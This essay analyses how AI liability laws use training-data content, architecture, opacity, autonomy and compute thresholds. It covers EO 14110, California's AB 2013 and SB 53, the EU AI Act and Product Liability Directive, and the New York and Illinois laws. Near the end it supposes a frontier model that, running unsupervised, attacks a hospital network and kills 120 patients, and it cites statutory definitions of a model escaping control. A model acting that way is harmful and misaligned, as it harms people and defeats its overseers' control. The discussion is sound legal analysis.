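California already requires developers to report data volume. Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, makes them publish summaries of their training data, including the number of "data points", which section 3111 of the California Civil Code lets them give in general ranges. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, complaining that the law defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge was not persuaded, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. A loose definition is tolerable when developers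 only have to publish an estimate, but it would be much less so if a difference of a few tokens decided who was liable for a disaster.

### The lower line for biology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is the main example of a rule that depended on what the data contained. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their plans, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

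The lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, made sense because these models are small. Heim and Koessler cite research that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed a dangerous tool of that size. The biological threshold was also stricter relative to the models of the time. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, but researchers estimated that one biological model had already passed 10^23.

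The number itself had a weaker basis. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological tools at all, because researchers have little evidence on how these tools improve with compute, and data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models. The category was also broad, since biological sequence data includes wheat genomes as well as influenza genomes.

System C, the protein designer, used exactly 10^23 FLOP. The order applied to models that used more than that, so it did not cover System C, though one more operation would have brought it in. Any numerical threshold has this problem at the edge. The word "primarily" was a bigger problem because the order's definition gave no percentage.

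Suppose C's developer added slightly more ordinary text than protein data to the training run. The data would no longer be primarily biological, so the threshold would rise to 10^26 FLOP. Total training compute would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, one five-hundredth of that threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training on the added text would cost about $70,000 in chip rental, which is cheap if it doesn't degrade the model.

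The opposite error, leaving out a model with substantial biological training, is worse. A general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of it on biological sequences, would have used 9 × 10^24 operations on biology. That is ninety times the biological threshold, yet the order would not have covered the model. A drafter could fix both problems by counting only the operations used on sequence data, regardless of what other data the run included.

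The low cost of these models creates another problem for liability. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold in biology would bring in a large number of developers, and many university departments could afford $70,000. A reporting duty would be a nuisance for them, but strict liability might bankrupt them without compensating the victims, since a laboratory of that size could never pay damages for 120 deaths.

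Executive Order 14110 did not create new liability for AI harms. If system C had killed 120 people before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, their families would still have had to sue under ordinary liability law.

### Personal data, illegal material and the GDPR's missing number

Some training data can cause harm in a model of any size. A small model trained on a clinic's records might reveal a patient's diagnosis, and one trained on sexual images of children can produce more of them. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is irrelevant to the risk of privacy and copyright violations, and favour rules for all general-purpose models, as in the EU's AI Act. The legal problem often begins when a developer collects the data, before training.

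European privacy law contains a volume trigger. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to assess the risks to people's privacy before certain kinds of processing "on a large scale", but it doesn't define how large that is. Heim and Koessler report that member states had to set their own thresholds and chose different ones, mostly based on how many people the data concern. The same activity may therefore require an assessment in one country but not in another.

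Counting the people in a dataset is a better guide to the harm from a leak than counting tokens. A million tokens could be one person's emails over many years or a line each about 50,000 patients. This suggests that a volume trigger for AI liability can work when its unit matches the harm. Tokens don't match the harm from a cyberattack or a designed virus the way a count of people matches the harm from a leak.

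The GDPR also keeps the vague term "large scale" out of its compensation rules. The term helps determine who must carry out an assessment in advance, so a disagreement about scale can leave a company with some paperwork or a fine. Under Article 82, anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, even if the organisation holds data on only a few people.

### What the developer chose

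The best argument for a data trigger is that developers choose their data and can record their choices as they make them. A firm that trains a model on pathogen genomes can foresee a particular kind of accident, whereas a firm that passes 10^26 operations knows only that its model will probably be powerful. The firm can also easily list its sources and filters, while an injured person can discover none of this alone, so it would be reasonable to ask the firm to explain its choices. If a developer trained on data about listed pathogens and its model then helped someone spread one of them, a statute might presume that the data contributed to the harm.

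Such a presumption would also apply to vaccine developers, who need the same sequences. And the argument that developers choose their training data is weaker for general-purpose models. A person reading five tokens a second would need about 95,000 years to read fifteen trillion tokens. The developer of a model that size has chosen its sources and filters but not each document, and a court should judge it on the filtering.

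Tracing a harm to particular data is the more serious obstacle. To prove causation in the usual way, a claimant would have to show that the harm would not have happened without the disputed data. The direct test is to retrain the model without that data, which at the same 2024 prices would cost about $140 million in chip rental for system A and about $70,000 for system C. For A, the result might still be inconclusive, because the same dangerous facts could appear in hundreds of other documents. For C, the test is hardly necessary, because a protein-design model trained without protein data would be useless. A content trigger therefore suits narrow models trained on one dangerous kind of data but is poorly suited to general-purpose models.

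Developers also object that their choice of data is a trade secret. In its case against California, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). This is a fair objection to publishing the details, but a much weaker one to disclosing them in a lawsuit, where a judge can forbid the other side from sharing the documents.

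### What California's summaries give an injured person

Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to the public in California, including free ones, if they were released in or after 2022. Developers must disclose information about their training data on twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer cleaned the data and why, and whether it used synthetic data. The law sets no minimum size, so systems A, B and C would all have to comply if they were public generative systems. It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems.

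If the summary named system A's developer as the source of the training data, someone injured by system B would learn of a second company she might sue. But real summaries are vaguer. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings might find a source and a range of dates to check, but the law does not require a searchable list of works.

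The vagueness was partly deliberate. The law firm ECJ says an earlier draft required a "description of each dataset", which legislators replaced with a "high-level summary" because a developer's selection of data might itself be proprietary. ECJ doubts that a single summary of all the datasets together satisfies the law, but no court has settled the point. The law also has no penalties of its own. The attorney general can choose to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. An injured person can use a summary to work out which documents to demand in court, but the summary is unlikely to prove her case.

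This modest law may not survive. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it while xAI's case continued. He found the company's trade secret claims too general, and held that the law probably regulates commercial speech, which the American constitution protects less strictly than other speech. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges who heard the case on 18 November seemed sceptical of its arguments. They had not published a decision by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remained in force.

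California defends the law as a way to help consumers choose between models, and the commercial-speech ruling depends on that purpose. A version written mainly to help people sue might face a stricter test.

### Would Congress override it?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden California's Assembly Bill 2013 for three years. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Trahan's office objected that the California law has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest companies. The draft would have required transparency only from frontier developers, while preserving common-law claims, including product liability. Someone injured by system B or C could therefore still have sued, but without a public summary to start from.

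The sponsors later split up the draft and moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. That bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas do not include training data, so the California law looks safer from preemption than it did in June, unless a court read "risk transparency" broadly. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text.

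President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order is not a statute. On 2 December 2026, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes a broad override of state law less likely, though Trahan's part in the June draft shows that some Democrats were willing to give up this particular law.

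## Model architecture, opacity and autonomy as triggers

If compute is too crude a measure and data is too hard to trace, a legislature could look at how a system is built. Several laws and bills already do this in their definitions of AI. Strictly, a model's architecture is the arrangement of its parameters, but legal debates use the word, or related terms, for four different properties. The first is whether the system learned its behaviour from data or follows rules that people wrote. The second is its number of parameters. The third is opacity, which means that nobody can say why the system produced a particular output. The fourth is autonomy, which means that the system acts without a person approving each step.

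System A is the general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and system D is the program of hand-written rules.

| Property | System A | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behaviour | Learned from data | Written by people |
| Parameters | About 470 billion, at 150 tokens per parameter | None |
| Opaque? | Largely, even to its developer | Not to someone who can read the code |
| Autonomous? | Depends on how people use it | Depends on how people use it |

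### Learned or written by hand

If system D closes a valve at the wrong pressure, a court can ask whether the person who wrote the rule that closed it was careless. Nobody wrote such a rule for system A, which learned its behaviour from data. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that a program that learns from data may reach a solution its programmer never considered, and this is the main reason for treating learned systems differently.

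The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI using an annex that listed techniques, including machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical methods. Read literally, the list covered much ordinary statistical software. The Act adopted in 2024 has no such list. Its definition depends on whether a machine-based system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

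The revised definition still covers some hand-written software. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules defined by people, but includes logic-based systems that infer from encoded knowledge. If system D shuts a valve at a fixed pressure, it is outside the definition. If it chains two thousand medical rules together to reach a diagnosis, it is probably inside, even though people wrote every rule. The definition determines who owes duties under the AI Act, but an injured person's right to compensation depends on other law.

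Two American bills treat rule-based software differently. Tsalidis's product liability bill excludes conventional software that runs "solely through predetermined rules" without learning, adapting or producing anything beyond its explicit programming. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal product liability bill in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of it, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, gives a definition that covers "statistical or symbolic models" and other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static". Symbolic models include hand-written logical ones. The definition would cover System D and, read literally, a spreadsheet that suggests how much stock to order.

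Tsalidis's exclusion makes little difference to system D, which is not a frontier model anyway, but it could cause disputes about learned models. A developer can fix a model's parameters before release, and the model then applies the same arithmetic to every input. A defence lawyer might call that software running on predetermined rules. The argument is weak, since nobody explicitly programmed the outputs, but the words "dynamic or static" in the AI LEAD Act would rule it out.

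The broad definition seems better for liability because hand-written software can also kill people. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, partly because of errors in its control software. A broad definition adds little burden in product liability, since the claimant still has to prove a defect. But in a law that imposed safety duties on everyone it covered, the same definition would burden anyone who wrote a spreadsheet.

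### What a parameter count leaves out

Parameters at least give architecture a number, but for mixture-of-experts models the total can be very misleading.

Take a model that holds a trillion parameters and uses about 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on fifteen trillion tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A conventional model with 400 billion parameters, by contrast, uses all of them for every token. Training it on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times as much as the trillion-parameter model. A liability rule with a threshold of 500 billion parameters would apply to the trillion-parameter model but not to the conventional one, which took more compute to train.

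A trillion-parameter model that uses only 50 billion parameters for each token can store more than an ordinary model with 50 billion, because it uses different parameters for different tokens. Neither the total nor the active count is a good measure of what the model can do. The EU's AI Act makes the number of parameters only one of several criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

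A court also cannot tell from a system's size whether it will be able to follow the system's reasoning. Bathaee's examples of black boxes include support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of learning algorithm than the neural networks behind today's language models. They sort cases by finding geometric patterns in spaces with too many dimensions for anyone to picture. In contrast, a credit-scoring formula with ten weights learned from data is easy to read.

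### Acting without approval

Selbst wrote in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that most AI tools helped people make decisions in fields such as medicine and finance rather than acting autonomously. By contrast, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes systems that negotiate and adapt to obstacles. Advisory tools still exist, and the same model can either advise or act. A law firm might have system A draft letters for a lawyer to sign, while a retailer lets it pay suppliers. System D can also be autonomous, since a rule-based trading program may place thousands of orders without asking anyone.

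Autonomy depends on how a deployer uses a system, so a developer can't always know it in advance the way it can know compute.

The case that autonomy tracks danger is much stronger, because nobody catches an autonomous system's mistakes before they take effect. Suppose the retailer's system makes 10,000 payments a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. Without supervision, it makes ten wrong payments a day. A clerk who spots nine errors in ten would cut that to one. But a clerk who has to approve all 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, and will probably spot very few errors. A statute that applied a stricter rule only when no human was involved would therefore give the retailer a reason to hire a clerk who prevents few errors.

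Tsalidis's bill makes autonomy a factor in deciding whether a model is defective. The controls a court looks for would depend on how the model operates. They include approval of each action when it works interactively, live monitoring when a person supervises it, and limits set at the design stage when it runs on its own. A control that is impractical under realistic conditions would not by itself protect the developer. The bill also bars the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

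In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha separates harms that trace back to human design, such as flawed code, from those caused by the AI's own judgement, which humans influenced but did not design. The distinction helps explain why old legal categories fit awkwardly, but it would be hard to apply at trial. The developer designed the training that produces a model's judgement, so either side could describe the same output in the way that suited it.

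### Two kinds of opacity

An injured person may be unable to find out why an AI system gave a harmful answer, either because the company is withholding the relevant documents and code or because the company does not know why itself. A court can remedy the first problem by ordering disclosure. In the second case, the company could in principle record every operation behind an answer, but a judge still could not determine from that record why, for example, the model recommended the wrong drug.

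Bathaee thinks this second kind of opacity undermines two of the most common tests in American law, intent and causation. Courts use emails, memos and cross-examination to work out what people intended and could foresee. A black-box system provides no such evidence, and courts can infer little from its behaviour about the intentions of people who could not predict it. The claimant may then lose because the evidence she needs does not exist.

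He rejects both mandatory transparency and strict liability as a general rule. Some kinds of AI might be unable to meet a transparency requirement, which would then amount to a ban on them, and the compliance costs would keep small companies out of the market. He thinks strict liability works only where a developer can predict the harm well enough to take precautions or buy insurance.

His alternative is a sliding scale based on transparency and human supervision.

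| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation | Relying on a system one can't understand is evidence about intent and foreseeability |
| Less supervision | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the creator or user supervised the system carelessly | The creator or user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

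If a doctor uses system A to suggest doses and checks each one, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on suggestions she could not fully explain. If a clinic lets A set doses by itself, the court would ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of deploying an opaque system that way, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. Bathaee accepts a rule equivalent to strict liability in the most dangerous settings. For claims that depend on the reasons for a decision, such as some antitrust and securities claims, he would make whoever relies on an autonomous black box prove that its decision was justified.

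His objection to strict liability is weaker than the rest. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know roughly how often a model fails and how much the failures cost, but not why it fails. Insurers may lack those figures for a new kind of system or a very rare disaster, but that is because they have too little experience with it, which could also be true of a transparent system.

### Proving a defect without an explanation

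Other scholars doubt that opacity undermines existing law so much. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never described anyone's inner state, since courts routinely infer it from conduct or impute it to organisations. Abraham and Sharkey go further in the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability*, posted on LexBlog. They argue that many claims can avoid the black-box problem entirely, because the legal standards concern whether the defendant behaved reasonably or the product's design was defective, and neither depends on how the system reached its decision.

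In many cases, a court can have good evidence of a design defect without any theory of what went wrong inside the model. Suppose a patient's lawyer asks a medical chatbot the same question a thousand times and thirty answers recommend a fatal dose, while a rival chatbot recommends one only once in the same test. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that difficulty of proof is an old problem. American courts introduced strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century partly because someone hurt by an exploding bottle could not show what had gone wrong in the factory.

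Some claims are harder to prove. A chatbot may have given its answer after a long conversation that nobody saved, or the developer may have replaced the model before the claim began. A disaster may not recur under test. The claimant may also have to show that a different design would have prevented the harm, and with a learned model the experts may be unable to tell without retraining it. Claimants in these cases need some help with proof, but that help should depend on the difficulty they actually face rather than on the type of model.

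### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law now takes this approach. Directive 2024/2853 (Council of the EU, 2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for death, injury and certain other damage caused by defective products. It counts all software as a product, whether learned or hand-written, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Commercial versions of systems A and D would both be covered, so an injured person doesn't have to argue whether D is "AI".

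A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions in Article 10 make this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

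Article 10(4) covers the opacity that remains after disclosure. It applies when

- the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and
- she shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The court must then presume whatever the claimant could not prove, and the defendant may rebut the presumption. The preamble mentions machine learning as one kind of complexity, alongside innovative medical devices and the links between drugs and disease. It adds that the claimant must argue that her difficulties are excessive but need not prove this or explain the AI system's specific characteristics.

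Suppose the evidence makes it 65% probable that a fault in an AI-controlled insulin pump caused a patient's collapse. In a country whose courts demand a high degree of probability, the patient would lose under the usual rule. Under Article 10(4), she could win unless the manufacturer rebutted the presumption, if the court takes "likely" to mean more probable than not. The difference would be smaller in the United States, where civil courts already use roughly that standard.

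The law firm Jones Day warns, in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, that the presumptions might "significantly erode" the rule that the claimant bears the burden of proof. The warning is reasonable if courts decide that every case involving a neural network is excessively difficult to prove. The preamble requires courts to assess difficulty case by case, but it requires so little of the claimant that the condition could become a formality.

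Opacity can also help the manufacturer. Article 11 exempts a company from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the company controlled the product. The test refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. But a developer of system A could argue that nobody in the world could have found a particular flaw among hundreds of billions of parameters. A claimant who won the presumption because the model is hard to understand might then lose the case for the same reason. How often this happens will depend on whether courts expect developers to find flaws by extensive testing, which does not require understanding the parameters.

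### Where the member states stand

The directive applies to products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026, the deadline for all 27 member states to write it into national law. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless a later substantial modification in effect makes it a new product.

Many EU states were late in implementing the new Product Liability Directive. With less than four months until the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished too, and its act appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft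 by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Austria, the consultation had closed on 12 November but the government had not yet sent parliament a bill, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a business owner's blog post also dated 4 December.

During the delay, someone hurt in Ireland by a newly released model could not rely directly on Article 10(4) against its developer, because a directive binds governments and does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Irish courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might have a claim against the state for failing to act.

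National versions also differ, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive allows. In Germany, the DIHK, the national chamber of commerce, complained that the government's draft went further on the burden of proof than the directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. Parliament kept the burden-of-proof provisions and widened the disclosure rules, so courts can now order third parties as well as defendants to produce evidence. If system B learned from system A's outputs, someone suing B's maker could ask for documents from A's developer, though the developer might refuse on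 trade-secret grounds.

### Neutrality, incentives and danger

Many lawyers hold that the law should be technology-neutral, meaning that similar harms should have similar legal consequences whatever technology caused them. If systems A and D each kill 120 people, it is hard to justify giving D's victims a weaker claim because a person wrote its software. This objection counts against a definition such as Tsalidis's when the definition decides who can claim. It has little force against Article 10(4), which could also help D's victims if D were two million lines of tangled code.

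A special rule for opaque systems could also lead companies to sell worse products. Suppose a firm can sell hospitals either a readable formula that misses 12 tumours in 100 or an opaque model that misses 5. If the firm is strictly liable for the model's mistakes but liable for the formula's only when it has been careless, it may prefer to sell the formula, and doctors would then miss seven more tumours in every hundred. The directive avoids this distortion by applying the same liability to both products. However, it gives the firm only a weak incentive to sell the better one, since Article 7 provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

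If the burden of proof is left unchanged and victims must explain a failure in order to win, developers gain by building systems that nobody can explain and by keeping few records. The directive partly prevents this. Under its preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging functions should be presumed defective, as should the product of a company that withholds evidence.

The most fundamental objection to using opacity as a trigger is that it may not make a system more dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before scientists worked out how it acts. Sharkey compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve on aggregate data about risks and benefits and then keep monitoring, because new dangers emerge once many people take them. An opaque model with a long record of safe use may be a better choice than a readable program that nobody has tested properly.

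Still, opacity makes some precautions harder. When a programmer finds a bad rule in system D, she can correct it and look up which other rules depend on it. When A's developer trains the model to stop giving a dangerous answer, the model may still give it if a user words the question differently. A careful developer would therefore test more before release and monitor more closely afterwards, and a court can already consider both in an ordinary negligence case. Opacity is a reason to expect more care from developers, but not to hold them liable when they have taken it.

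## Compute thresholds that impose safety duties, and what a breach means in court

Legislatures have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers owe safety duties to the state. None of the enacted laws lets a person injured by a model sue simply because its developer broke such a duty. The injured person can still sue for negligence under ordinary law, and the breach may help prove that the developer was careless.

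### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious and widespread harm that comes with the most capable models. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

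The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides. A provider would have a decent case for an inefficient 2023 model that newer small models outperform, but probably a poor one for System A, which used twenty times the threshold.

The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on capability benchmarks, the model's reach in the EU market and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. System B, distilled from system A with a tenth of the threshold compute, could still come under the duties if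 it scored highly on benchmarks or became popular. System C, the protein designer, would probably stay outside, because these rules cover only general-purpose models. The annex does not weight its criteria, so the developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines, although dozens of models had reached it by then.

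The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. None of that money goes to people harmed by its model.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of a duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. National law fills some of the gap. Germany's civil code makes anyone who breaks a statute meant to protect others liable for the resulting damage, though lawyers disagree about which parts of the AI Act qualify. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a claimant could argue that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is a mandatory safety rule, so a court must presume the product defective if the provider breaches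 that duty. The provider would answer that the duty governs how a company manages its risks and sets no standard for the product itself. Courts have not yet settled the question.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California nearly passed a law with much stronger duties. Under the June 2024 version of the bill, as analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices when training began.

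The cost condition would usually have been the stricter one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026. System A, with 2 × 10^26, would have cost $140 million in 2024, so the bill would have covered it. Trained 2.1 years later, it would have cost $70 million and fallen outside the bill. A new state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million. The bill's reach would therefore have shrunk as chips became cheaper, even though better training methods make a run of the same size more capable.

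Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

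The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For system A, those maximums are $14 million and $42 million, counting only chip rental at 2024 prices. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought damages for the people affected. Courts would have disregarded corporate structures that developers had set up to avoid liability. In August, legislators replaced the bill's duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a weaker duty of reasonable care, then passed it.

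Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even a model's most basic functions, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

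Newsom's first objection is right that compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, since the bill would not have covered system B or C. That justifies adding rules for small dangerous models, but it is a weak reason to have none for large ones. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they do, and a disclosure duty does less damage than a ban on release if the threshold picks out the wrong models.

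### One template in three states

California, New York and Illinois now have very similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a few months later the legislature replaced its text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which closely follows the Californian model. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its title differs by one word from that of the bill that would shield developers from liability.

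| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
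| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans from 2028 |

In all three states, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can adapt to many tasks. System C doesn't meet that definition, so it would be outside these laws even if its training had taken 10^27 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, so post-training can take a model past the threshold. Responsibility for changes that someone else makes is a separate problem.

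Everyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new release, on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan that sets out how they assess catastrophic risks, when they use outside testers, how they protect a model's parameters from theft and how they decide whether to release it.

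The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

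The main penalties apply only to developers that pass the revenue test. A startup with $400 million in revenue that trained a model like system A and then concealed a fatal incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general would need some other statute to fine it. Even for larger developers, the penalties are small relative to revenue, since $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million threshold. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, an earlier version of the New York bill had penalties of $10 million and $30 million and prohibited developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

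### Why injured people get no claim under these laws

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the RAISE Act's penalty provision, rules out any private right of action for violations, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't expressly rule one out, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and California courts recognise a private claim for breach of a statute only if the legislature intended one. California does let employees sue if they face retaliation for reporting a serious danger, and they can recover their legal fees.

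There is a reasonable case for leaving enforcement to the attorney general. A developer that publishes its safety plan a month late has broken the law without hurting anyone in particular, and private lawsuits over such lapses would mostly enrich lawyers. But an attorney general has limited staff and may hesitate to sue a large employer. If system A killed 120 people after its developer broke these rules, the state might collect $1 million, none of which would go to the families.

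But the families would keep their ordinary claims, because all three laws preserve rights and remedies under existing law and state that the new duties add to existing ones. The families could sue for negligence and use the breach as evidence.

### A breach as proof of carelessness

The strength of that evidence depends on a doctrine called negligence per se. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety statute without a good excuse is enough to establish carelessness if the legislature wrote the statute to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect people like the claimant. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused her injury.

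The three states give a breach different weight. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. New York courts treat the breach of a state statute that sets a specific duty as negligence in itself. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is prima facie evidence of negligence, so a jury may rely on it, but the defendant can rebut that evidence by showing that it acted reasonably.

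Suppose system A's developer publishes a plan promising that outside testers will check every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer then skips the tests to meet a release date, and the model, running unsupervised, attacks a hospital network. As a result, 120 patients die. All three laws require large developers to follow their own plans, so the developer has broken a statutory duty (in Illinois, only from 2028). An unsupervised cyberattack that kills more than 50 people is also the kind of accident these laws describe. The families must still prove causation by showing that the tests would probably have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. A commitment in the plan to withhold any model that failed would help them prove the second point.

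Small changes to the facts would make the breach much less useful. If the 120 patients died because doctors followed system A's bad dosing advice, no weapon, crime or loss of control was involved, and the developer could argue that the legislature was addressing a different danger. If the cyberattack killed one patient, the developer could argue that these laws are about mass disasters. The patient's family could reply that loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes only one death. If the developer's only breach was leaving the supported languages out of its report, the breach caused none of the harm.

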